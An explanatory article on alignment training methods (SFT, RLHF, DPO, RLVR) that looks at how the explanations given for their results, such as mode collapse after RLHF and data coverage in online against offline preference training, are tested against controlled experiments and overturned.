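# How explanations of why alignment methods work are tested and overturned

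## Training methods, their results and the explanations given for them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far. It writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers then use alignment training to get the model to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests.

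People who introduce a new alignment method usually report that it raised some score, then offer an explanation. They measure the score in an experiment but often don't test the explanation, and readers repeat it anyway. Telling the result apart from the explanation takes some knowledge of what the methods do.

### How the methods work

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. A developer collects prompts $x$ with example answers $y^*$, from people or from another model. Training raises the probability of each example answer by minimizing the loss $-\log \pi(y^* \mid x)$, averaged over the examples, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. This loss does not reward other good answers that are missing from the data. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that a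 model flexible enough to reach the minimum would put all its probability on the one example answer.

For many tasks, people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Developers therefore have the SFT model produce pairs of answers, have people or another model choose the better one, and train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score $r(x,y)$ that fits those choices. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, this probability is 50%, and if $y_1$ scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%.

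Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, while charging it for drifting away from the model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the model produces. The second contains the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. This divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers from the model in training. It is zero when the two models agree and grows when the new model often writes things that the starting model almost never would. The hyperparameter $\beta$, a setting that the developer picks before training, determines how strongly the objective penalises drift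 from the starting model. The standard algorithm for optimising this objective is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

In theory, this objective has an exact solution, which gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. If two answers were equally likely in the starting model and their rewards differ by 1, the one with the higher reward becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. Two answers with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model.

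Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used that solution to get rid of the separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization* they turned the formula round, so that it expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on triples of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

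$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g(y_w) - g(y_l))\big)\right], \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. The term $g(y_w)$ measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and $g(y_l)$ measures the same for the rejected answer. Their difference, times $\beta$, is the margin by which the model now ranks the pair correctly. The function $\sigma$ turns that margin into the probability of the human choice, and the outer $-\log$ makes the loss large when this probability is low.

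At the first step both ratios equal one, the margin is zero, and the loss is $\log 2$ for every pair. Each update then pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down, pushing harder on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. But the loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected one's probability drops faster.

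RLHF with PPO is online training, meaning that the model learns from new answers it keeps producing as it changes. DPO in its original form is offline, because the pairs come from a fixed dataset. One can also apply the DPO loss to freshly sampled pairs, so the loss and the source of the data can be varied separately, but a plain comparison of PPO with DPO changes both. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places both methods in a wider family called preference fine-tuning.

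Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether a program passes its tests. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits which numbers training may change, and it can be used with any loss. The developer freezes the original weights, adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to a weight matrix $W$, and trains only $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 16, this reduces the number of trainable values from 16.8 million to about 131,000.

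### Folk explanations and the claim "because of C"

A result is a measured difference between two conditions. For example, an RLHF model and an SFT model might each write sixteen summaries of the same post, and the RLHF model's summaries might resemble one another more. The claim that reward maximisation narrows the output is a hypothesis about that result, as long as its proponent can name an outcome that would count against it. It becomes a tested mechanism once someone has varied the reward pressure, held everything else fixed, and found that the narrowing changed with it, in a set-up where rival explanations predicted something different. A folk explanation is a widely repeated account of why a method works that has not been tested against its rivals in this way.

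Folk explanations can be true, and part of their appeal is that many have respectable theory behind them. For instance, when Rafailov and colleagues introduce the RLHF objective, they remark that the KL term keeps the model's output varied and prevents it from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. The formula makes this plausible, since the penalty pulls the model back towards a more varied reference model. But the remark is a claim about what happens in training, so experiments can check it.

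Most explanations of this sort have the form "method M beats baseline B because of C", where the baseline is the method or model used for comparison. The argument for such a claim needs three premises:

1. M was used, and it really beats B in a fair comparison.
2. C is present in M, and weaker or absent in B.
3. The difference shrinks when C alone is removed or equalised.

"Beats" can stand for any difference that needs explaining, including a harmful one. If the first premise fails, there may be no difference to explain, or it may belong to another method. If the second fails, both sides share C, so C cannot account for the difference. The third premise takes the most work to test because two trained models nearly always have confounds, other differences that could produce the gap by themselves. Ruling them out takes an ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient at a time.

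Refuting a premise removes the support it gave to a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false or provide evidence for the opposite claim.

### Mode collapse in text-davinci-002

In 2022 janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post whose original title ended with "due to RLHF". It compared two OpenAI models, the older `davinci` and the instruction-following `text-davinci-002`. When asked "are bugs real?" repeatedly, `text-davinci-002` gave nearly the same reply each time, saying there is no one answer, with many tokens at a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, `davinci` spread its probability fairly evenly with a small bump at 42, while `text-davinci-002` strongly favored 97. Its distribution was no more even when the prompt said the number came from a fair die.

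janus called this mode collapse, a term for a model that concentrates on a few outputs where many would do. An obvious suspicion is that the model was merely running at too low a temperature, the setting that makes sampling more or less random. janus tested this. Turning the temperature up to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text fell apart into word salad before it got away from the stock reply.

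RLHF looked like a very good explanation. To predict text well, a model has to stay uncertain where the text is uncertain, whereas maximising reward favours whichever answer scores best. There were also precedents. OpenAI researchers had trained a summarisation model too hard against its reward model, and its summaries all followed one template, misspellings included. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, told janus that the company had accidentally trained a model from those years too hard on positive sentiment, and that it steered every story to a wedding party.

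In the three premises, M is RLHF, B is the base model, C is the pressure towards high-reward answers, and the difference is the narrowness of the output. The first clause of the first premise turned out to be false. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, published that November, janus reported that OpenAI had not trained `text-davinci-002` with RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described RLHF, and people had assumed that the model on sale was the one in the paper, although a side note on OpenAI's blog had mentioned a "similar but slightly different" training method for the models on sale. janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months. None of them objected, which janus may have taken as confirmation.

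OpenAI soon published more detail, which a commenter relayed under the correction. The company had made `text-davinci-002` by SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that human labellers rated 7 out of 7. It used RLHF with PPO for the next model, `text-davinci-003`. Both models were built on `code-davinci-002`, so `davinci` had been the wrong baseline. That error probably mattered less, because janus had found that `davinci` and `code-davinci-002` made very similar random-number predictions.

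It is unclear whether C is absent from `text-davinci-002`. When asked, Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models. If these included RLHF models, fine-tuning may have copied habits that RLHF had produced. Keeping only the top-rated samples also selects for human approval, even without reinforcement learning. As for the third premise, nobody outside OpenAI could change the reward pressure alone and observe the effect.

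janus's observations about `text-davinci-002` still held, as did the wedding party example. janus concluded only that RLHF is not the only training method that produces mode collapse.

### The follow-up comparison

Four months later, a team at the same company tested the connection directly in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023). Because `text-davinci-003` was now available, they could compare a base model, a model fine-tuned on rated samples and a model trained with RLHF. They measured entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many options and low when nearly all of it is on one.

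The collapse onto 97 did not appear in the RLHF model. On another prompt, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three, but the team conceded that this result was weaker than it looked because `text-davinci-002` seemed not to be answering that prompt with numbers in the range. They saw no consistent pattern across four prompts. They also reran one of janus's more striking examples, a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot in which the narrator kept walking out. With the older `davinci`, the narrator left too, in six of the ten completions they list.

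The team suggested that RLHF might even be the safer method because its KL penalty keeps the trained model close to an earlier one, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. In the standard pipeline, however, that earlier model is the SFT model, which weakens the argument because the penalty can at best preserve the variety that remains after SFT.

Commenters raised a harder objection about the measurement. One had found that `text-davinci-003` wrote greeting-card poetry whatever the request, far more persistently than `text-davinci-002`. Next-token entropy can miss this sameness entirely, because a model can vary its wording and still end every story at a wedding party. The commenter suggested comparing the meanings of whole samples. A member of the team had tried this with OpenAI's embedding model, which represents a text as a list of numbers, but gave up because it placed similar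 completions far apart.

The team called themselves "confident but not certain", and pointed out that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 had since shown an RLHF model with worse-calibrated probabilities than before. Their comparison is good evidence that janus's random-number example does not generalise to RLHF models. It cannot show that SFT is the actual cause, which would be a new claim of the same form, with SFT as M, and would need the same three premises. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data of either model, so a difference between them could come from the method, the data or the amount of training.

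### Controlled studies of RLHF and diversity

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran the control that both posts lacked. They trained their own models to summarise Reddit posts, all from the base model LLaMA 7B, first with SFT and then with RLHF. They sampled sixteen summaries for each of 500 posts and scored the variety of each set by distinct word sequences, similarity of meaning, and how often the summaries contradicted one another.

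RLHF cut variety sharply on the first two measures and made no meaningful difference on the third. In a second comparison, which used one summary from each of many posts, RLHF also reduced variety, but by much less. This comparison included a control, best-of-16 sampling, which draws sixteen answers from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It uses the same reward model but never updates the language model's weights. On the first two measures, its output was at least as varied as the SFT model's. Selecting for high reward therefore cannot fully explain the drop in variety, which suggests that the optimisation itself contributes.

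They also tested the belief that the KL penalty protects variety, which implies that a larger $\beta$ should give more of it. In their runs, a larger $\beta$ lowered the quality of the summaries, as expected, but also lowered their variety. The formula for the ideal solution gives little reason to expect this drop in variety, because that solution approaches the more varied SFT model as $\beta$ grows.

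Later citations tend to omit the finding's limits. In initial experiments on general instruction-following, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences. They suspected that their measures, built for short texts, were at fault, and noted that RLHF models write longer answers, which confounds such scores. They also compared RLHF with SFT, which measures how much variety RLHF removes after SFT but not how much SFT had already removed from the base model. Yet Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, in conference slides for *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, cite the finding for the claim that SFT models do not lose diversity.

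In 2026 several groups measured the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) separately from those of RLHF. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that output narrows after SFT across many models. Three of these had only been pretrained before SFT, so earlier RLHF could not have caused the narrowing. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random integer from 1 to 100. To see where such behaviour comes from, they asked models to sample from stated distributions and measured the total variation distance between request and output, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. The distance rose from 0.20 in the base version of Mistral-7B to 0.45 in the tuned version, which its makers describe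 as trained by SFT without RLHF.

Jang and colleagues also ran a test close to the one the third premise requires. They took the difference in weights between a base model and its tuned successor, and added increasing fractions of it to the base. Sampling worsened as they added more, even beyond the amount that reproduces the released model. To rule out further training of any kind as the cause, they tested a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens of non-instruction text. It sampled about as well as its base (a distance of 0.17 against 0.20), while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.54. This ties the effect firmly to instruction tuning, but not to one method, because the distance grew at each stage in the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released every intermediate model. It was 0.24 for the base, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR.

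*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines whether the loss of diversity comes from the training method or the data. It uses Olmo 3, a family of open models that includes two lines trained with the same sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR but on different data. The Think line was trained on the reasoning traces of two teacher models, and the Instruct line on a broader mixture. A third line, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to RLVR. The table shows how much the diversity of meaning among sampled answers changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity over 15 tasks.

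| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

In the Think line, the collapse in variety appears to come from SFT rather than DPO, while in the Instruct line DPO accounts for a much larger share. These findings come from observing released models, not from experiments that varied the training data. The two lines are also not fully separate, because the developers started Instruct's SFT stage from the Think model, which had already lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore say that the place of the collapse "co-varies" with the data. They also show that some of the lost variety was among wrong answers. When they counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on the programming test HumanEval, but 83% remained on a test of following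 precise instructions.

The RL-Zero row seems to show that reinforcement learning does not cause the loss of variety, which conflicts with recent theory. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, that under common settings the RLHF-style objective itself specifies a narrow target, whatever algorithm is used to optimise it. The formula given earlier suggests how. If several correct answers earn the same reward, they keep their starting ratios, so an answer that was rare at the start stays rare relative to the common one, and a low $\beta$ removes nearly all answers with lower rewards. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward itself. The RL-Zero results are easier to reconcile with this theory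 when accuracy is taken into account. RL-Zero models solved only 50 to 61% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, against 93% for Think, so they had kept their variety but had also moved much less far towards reliable answers.

The evidence on SFT is also mixed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. SFT's effect depends partly on what counts as diversity. In *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a controlled study from the research group EleutherAI, SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the spread of next-token predictions and on the variety of finished texts, which is roughly what the critics of the 2023 comparison had suspected.

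Whether fine-tuning appears to reduce variety also depends on what the model is compared with. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with the people they should resemble instead of with a base model. It divides the chance that two of a model's answers to the same question coincide by the same chance for human answers, so a ratio above 1 means the model has too little variety. On survey questions, three of four instruction-tuned models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and SFT with LoRA on enough real survey answers brought all four close to 1. On programming tasks, some models started with more variety than humans and others with less, and SFT moved both groups towards the human level. SFT reduces variety in other studies, but here it increased variety in models that had too little, because the example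 answers were varied.

The data therefore remain a serious alternative to the method as an explanation, for RLHF as much as for SFT. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that human annotators tend to favour the more typical of two equally correct answers. If so, even a perfect reward model would pass on that preference. Dierking and colleagues deliberately used one-sided data to train models towards one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. They used SFT on three models, DPO on one and RLHF on one. Under all three methods, the trained side came to dominate the models' ordinary answers, even on topics kept out of training. The models also became harder to steer to the other side by explicit instruction. Under RLHF and DPO, this loss of steerability was greater when the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, was weaker. The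 penalty did therefore help to preserve steerability in this setting, but that is a different measure from the variety of summaries that Kirk and colleagues had scored.

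## Data coverage as an explanation of why online training beats offline training

Developers who compare online with offline preference training usually find that online training produces a better model. This is puzzling because both methods learn from the same human judgements. Offline training uses the compared pairs directly, while online training uses them to train a reward model, which then scores the model's new answers. People don't judge those new answers, so online training gets no information about human preferences that offline training lacks.

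In ordinary reinforcement learning, online training is expected to beat offline training because a program that learns a game by playing it sees the true result of every move it tries, while a program learning from old game records does not. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that this reason does not carry over to RLHF, which offers only a learned estimate of the true reward.

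One common explanation is that online training has better data coverage. In terms of the three premises, M is online training, B is offline training and C is coverage. Researchers use "coverage" in two senses, and an experiment can rule out the explanation in one sense without ruling it out in the other.

### Two meanings of coverage

In the looser sense, coverage means the variety of answers in the training data. An offline dataset is fixed, while an online run keeps adding answers from a model that changes with every update, so its data should be more varied. Tang and colleagues state the hypothesis in this form.

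In reinforcement learning theory, coverage is a condition on probabilities. Let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the source of the data gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Let $\pi$ be a policy, the field's word for a model seen as a set of answer probabilities. The data cover $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C$$

Suppose a good policy would give a particular answer to a prompt 20% of the time, and the data source gives it 0.1% of the time. Then $C$ is at least 200, and a developer will see that answer, on average, about once in every thousand collected for the prompt. If the data source never gives the answer, no finite $C$ is large enough.

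A dataset can have coverage in one sense but not the other. A dataset with a thousand kinds of bad answer is varied but does not cover a policy that gives good ones. If a dataset instead contains nearly identical excellent answers, it almost perfectly covers a policy that gives only those answers, despite having little variety.

### The theoretical case for coverage

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) used the formal sense of coverage to prove that offline methods need broader data coverage than RLHF does. They assumed that the answers in the dataset come from the starting model, so that $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and compared two conditions. Global coverage requires the ratio to be at most a constant $C$ for every possible policy, including one that always gives the same bizarre answer, so the starting model must give every answer a probability of at least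 $1/C$. Local coverage requires this bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model.

DPO needs global coverage, while RLHF can work with local coverage. The difference comes from where each method applies the KL penalty, which RLHF computes on fresh answers from the model in training. If the learned rewards all lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the starting model scores at least $-R'$ on the RLHF objective, because its KL penalty is zero, and no model can get a reward above $R'$. A model that maximises the objective must score at least as well as the starting model, so its KL divergence from the starting model is at most $2R'/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty. The trained model therefore stays close to the starting model, and only the coverage of nearby policies matters.

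DPO's loss depends only on answers in the dataset. Song and colleagues prove the point with three possible answers, of which the starting model gives only two. Suppose the starting model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each and never gives $y_3$, and judges like $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally. The best model under the RLHF objective keeps those probabilities. But a model that gives the three answers 45%, 45% and 10% of the time has the same DPO loss, so DPO training doesn't favour the better model. The losses are equal because $y_1$ and $y_2$ have become less likely by the same factor, and the loss depends only on their relative change. On the RLHF objective the second model is infinitely bad, because it sometimes gives an answer that the starting model never gives, which makes its KL divergence infinite.

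When the right kind of coverage holds, the trained model falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the data. For DPO, $C$ is the global constant, and for RLHF it is the local one, which is never larger. A real language model gives every string some tiny probability, so the global constant is finite but astronomically large, and the bound for DPO is too loose to be useful. Because the bound covers the worst case, this does not imply that DPO will fail. RLHF can also fail on the three-answer example if the reward model assigns $y_3$ an enormous reward. Song and colleagues exclude this by assuming bounded rewards, which developers usually ensure by clipping or normalising them.

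Moving probability from answers in the data to answers outside it can also improve the model. In another of their examples, the three answers lie on a scale with $y_2$ halfway between $y_1$ and $y_3$, and the starting model gives each one a third of the time. Suppose the data contain only $y_1$ and $y_2$, and judges prefer $y_2$. A model that scores answers by their position on the scale will rate $y_3$ higher still. Training might move the probabilities to 9%, 24% and 67%, so that even $y_2$, the preferred answer, becomes less likely. This is the right outcome if judges would like $y_3$ best.

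To test their diagnosis, Song and colleagues built HyPO, a hybrid that trains on the DPO loss but adds a KL penalty computed on fresh answers from the model, without preference labels. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, HyPO raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Online data can therefore help just by keeping the model near its starting point. HyPO still scored below published results for PPO, so the missing penalty probably explains only part of the gap. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) likewise describe coverage as a contributing factor that cannot explain the whole gap.

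### The experiment by Tang and colleagues

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the coverage explanation, taking coverage to mean variety in the data. To stand in for human judges, they trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters, which takes a prompt and any two answers and predicts which answer people would prefer. They used it to relabel every pair in four datasets of human comparisons: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and side-by-side votes from Chat Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Online and offline training both started from those labels.

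The models in training had 770 million parameters. Both methods began with the same SFT model and minimised the IPO loss, a close relative of DPO. With $g(y)$ again standing for how much more likely an answer has become since training began (as a log ratio), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\,(g(y_w) - g(y_l)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right]$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between the two answers grows, but this loss is smallest at a specific margin. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in these experiments, that margin is reached when training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one by $e^5$, or about 148.

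The offline run used pairs from the relabelled dataset. The online run sampled two answers from the current model at every step, and a smaller preference model trained on the same dataset picked the better one. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and run lengths for the offline method, but used a single setting for the online one. That setting came partly from earlier work with extensive tuning on the summarisation task, so the online method also benefited somewhat from tuning.

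The golden judge scored each model by comparing its answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a reference model trained online against the same judge. Tang and colleagues plotted this win rate against KL divergence from the SFT model, which they treated as a limited resource that training uses up. In all the plots, win rates rose at first and then fell as the models overfitted to an imperfect training signal. At the same KL divergence, the online models generally won more often, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference in peaks was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for the other two.

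### The shuffling test

Online training differs from offline training in the variety of its data, but also in when each answer arrives. To hold variety fixed, Tang and colleagues did the following:

1. They ran the online method and saved everything it generated. Each step produced 32 prompts, each with two answers and a label from the smaller preference model. Over the default 4,000 steps, this makes about 128,000 pairs.
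2. They trained a fresh copy of the SFT model offline on the saved pairs in their original order. With the same start, loss and data, this should reproduce the online run. It did, to within about 0.1% on training statistics for most of the run, and the final model performed about as well.
3. They shuffled the saved pairs and trained offline on them, again with several learning rates and values of $\beta$.

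The shuffled data contain the same prompts, answers and labels that the online run used. If the variety of these data explained why online training wins, a model trained on the shuffled data should do as well as the online model. But overall it did little better than a model trained on the ordinary offline dataset. On Chat Arena, however, the shuffled run came much closer to the online one, and Tang and colleagues allow that the right data may be enough there. Chat Arena was also one of the two datasets where the gap between online and offline training was small to begin with.

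Tang and colleagues then shuffled the data to different degrees. Light shuffling had no noticeable effect on performance, which fell only when the order was heavily disturbed. They take this to mean that answers need not come from the current model itself, only from something close to it.

### What the shuffling test rules out

The result counts most clearly against variety. Equalising variety left most of the gap on most datasets, so the third premise fails for this loss and these small models.

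Whether the data have coverage in the formal sense depends largely on which policy they should cover. The saved answers come from every model that the online run passed through, including the last. If each of 4,000 steps contributed an equal share, the ratio for the last model cannot exceed 4,000, and it should be far lower because neighbouring models are much alike. The shuffled data therefore cover at least one good policy, the one that online training found, so a shortage of good answers cannot explain why the shuffled run did worse.

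The shuffling test provides no evidence against the global coverage explanation. The saved data still leave out nearly all the answers that some policy could give, and Song and colleagues argue that an offline method can drift towards such answers unchecked. That argument is compatible with a gap between online and shuffled training, although their theorem does not strictly apply here because it assumes that the data come from the starting model.

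Tang and colleagues considered whether shuffling might also do harm by moving poor answers from early in the run to the end of training. If so, a dataset with only good answers should help. They used the finished online model to generate both answers to every prompt, had the golden judge pick the winners, and trained offline on the result for 20,000 steps. The win rate rose slightly above that of the SFT model and stayed low. In theory, the IPO loss should produce a policy that improves on the source of its data, provided that the source gives every possible answer some probability. Here the resulting policy was far worse than the source. Tang and colleagues suspect that this condition was not met, because a finished model in practice produces only a small range of answers. The dataset covered a strong policy almost perfectly but contained few of the mediocre answers that the SFT model was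 giving.

To see what does help, they varied where the two answers in each pair came from. The golden judge labelled all the pairs.

| Source of the two answers | From or near the SFT model | Contrast within pairs | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | both | small | better |
| SFT model and online model at step 800 | one | large | better |
| Online model at steps 800 and 4,000 | neither | large | worse |
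| Online model at step 4,000, twice | neither | small | worse |

The original dataset counts as close to the SFT model because Tang and colleagues had trained that model to imitate both answers of every pair. Taking at least one answer from the SFT model helped, perhaps because the data then resemble what an online run would generate in its first steps. A larger contrast between the two answers did not help by itself.

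This makes the freshness of the data a good candidate for the cause, but shuffling doesn't isolate its effect. In the original order, each answer comes from the current model, and the answers gradually improve, so the model trains on crude pairs before polished ones. Shuffling removes both properties. A better control would train a different model on the saved pairs in their original order, which would preserve the gradual improvement but use another model's answers. The shuffling test was inspired by a 2021 reinforcement learning study by Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, whose design was closer to this control. One agent generated a stream of data, a second learned passively from the same stream, and the passive learner struggled.

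Tang and colleagues accidentally ran something close to such a control. When their replay of the online run was missing one or two batches, its learning curve diverged drastically from the original. But they do not say that the win rate fell, and light shuffling did not lower it, so this is only a hint that the exact match between model and data matters.

### Classification accuracy, loss type and model size

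A model trained on preference pairs can also be used to judge them, by checking which answer training has made relatively more likely. Tang and colleagues used this to test whether offline models write worse answers because they are worse at judging them. On the preference dataset, offline models picked the preferred answer 60 to 70% of the time and online models slightly less than half the time, yet the online models wrote better answers. Among the offline runs, this accuracy had little relation to the win rate.

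The coverage explanation fit the results better under a different loss, Best-of-2, which trains the model to imitate the winner of each pair and ignore the loser. Online training still beat ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, but training on the shuffled data now matched the online run over the range of KL divergence the runs reached. This would make sense if the leak described by Song and colleagues were part of the problem, because imitation raises the probability of the answers in the data and leaves less for unseen ones. But the shuffled data also contain better answers than the original dataset, so their advantage over it might come from quality rather than variety.

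The study's results for larger models are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that it refutes coverage. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 3 and 11 billion parameters. On two of three datasets, the gap between online training and training on the shuffled data shrank markedly as the models grew. The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank more slowly. Larger models may therefore get more of the online advantage from the data alone. The evidence is thin, because the larger models also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps.

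### Experiments on newer models

The online advantage also appears in newer models than the ones in that study, which were already old when it was published. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on answers from a copy of the model, and varied how often they updated the copy. Training is offline if the copy is never updated, because all the answers then come from the starting model, and fully online if it is updated at every step. The table gives accuracy on a mathematics test and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, with GPT-4 as judge.

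| Updates of the copy | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 steps | not tested | 78.7% |
| Every step (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Occasional updates achieve nearly all of the gain, which agrees with the finding on light shuffling. Offline training lagged well behind even though its data came from the starting model itself and so were as close to that model as possible. Closeness at the start is evidently not enough for a long run. Unlike the shuffling test, however, this experiment cannot separate variety from freshness, because more frequent updates make the answers fresher and also draw them from more versions of the model.

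In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) revive the formal explanation by treating coverage as something that changes during training. Their measure compares how widely the features of answers vary under the target policy and under the data source. Poor coverage makes the first batch of online data uninformative, but if the batch is large enough, the model still moves towards the target. Its next answers then cover the target better, which makes the next update more accurate, and the process repeats.

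In the idealised setting, an offline learner needs at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target, where $C$ measures how badly the starting model covers the target. If $C$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, that is 100,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. For an online learner, poor coverage adds only about $C$ times a logarithm, or a few thousand comparisons in this example. The online learner also needs comparisons to reach the desired precision, but that number does not grow with $C$.

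This result does not resolve the original puzzle, because the online learner in the proof receives fresh labels from the true source of preferences, whereas in RLHF the labels come from a reward model trained on the offline data. The theory also does not readily explain the shuffling test. It assumes that each update finds the exact minimum of its loss. Under that assumption, the order of the data should hardly matter, because a shuffled dataset still contains the informative later batches. Real training takes small steps, and the final model can depend on the order.

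Kim and colleagues also compared the two methods using labels from a reward model. On Reddit summaries, online DPO improved over five rounds, while offline DPO, which made five passes over the first round's data, stalled and then got worse. On general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three rounds of online DPO reached a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 45.4%, against 41.3% for three offline passes. These results are consistent with improving coverage but equally consistent with variety, because in the summarisation test the online run used new answers in every round while the offline run repeated its old ones.

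Online data are not always better. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice...?*, compared a model's own fresh answers with ready-made answers from a public dataset, using the same reward model to label both. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on its own answers raised the AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points, and training on the ready-made ones raised it by 3.1. The SFT version of Zephyr-7B, a weaker model, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from the ready-made ones. But once Zephyr had trained on the ready-made answers, a second round on its own answers added 12.5 points, while another round on the ready-made ones added 3.0. Phi-2, a smaller model, got slightly worse after a first round on its own answers.

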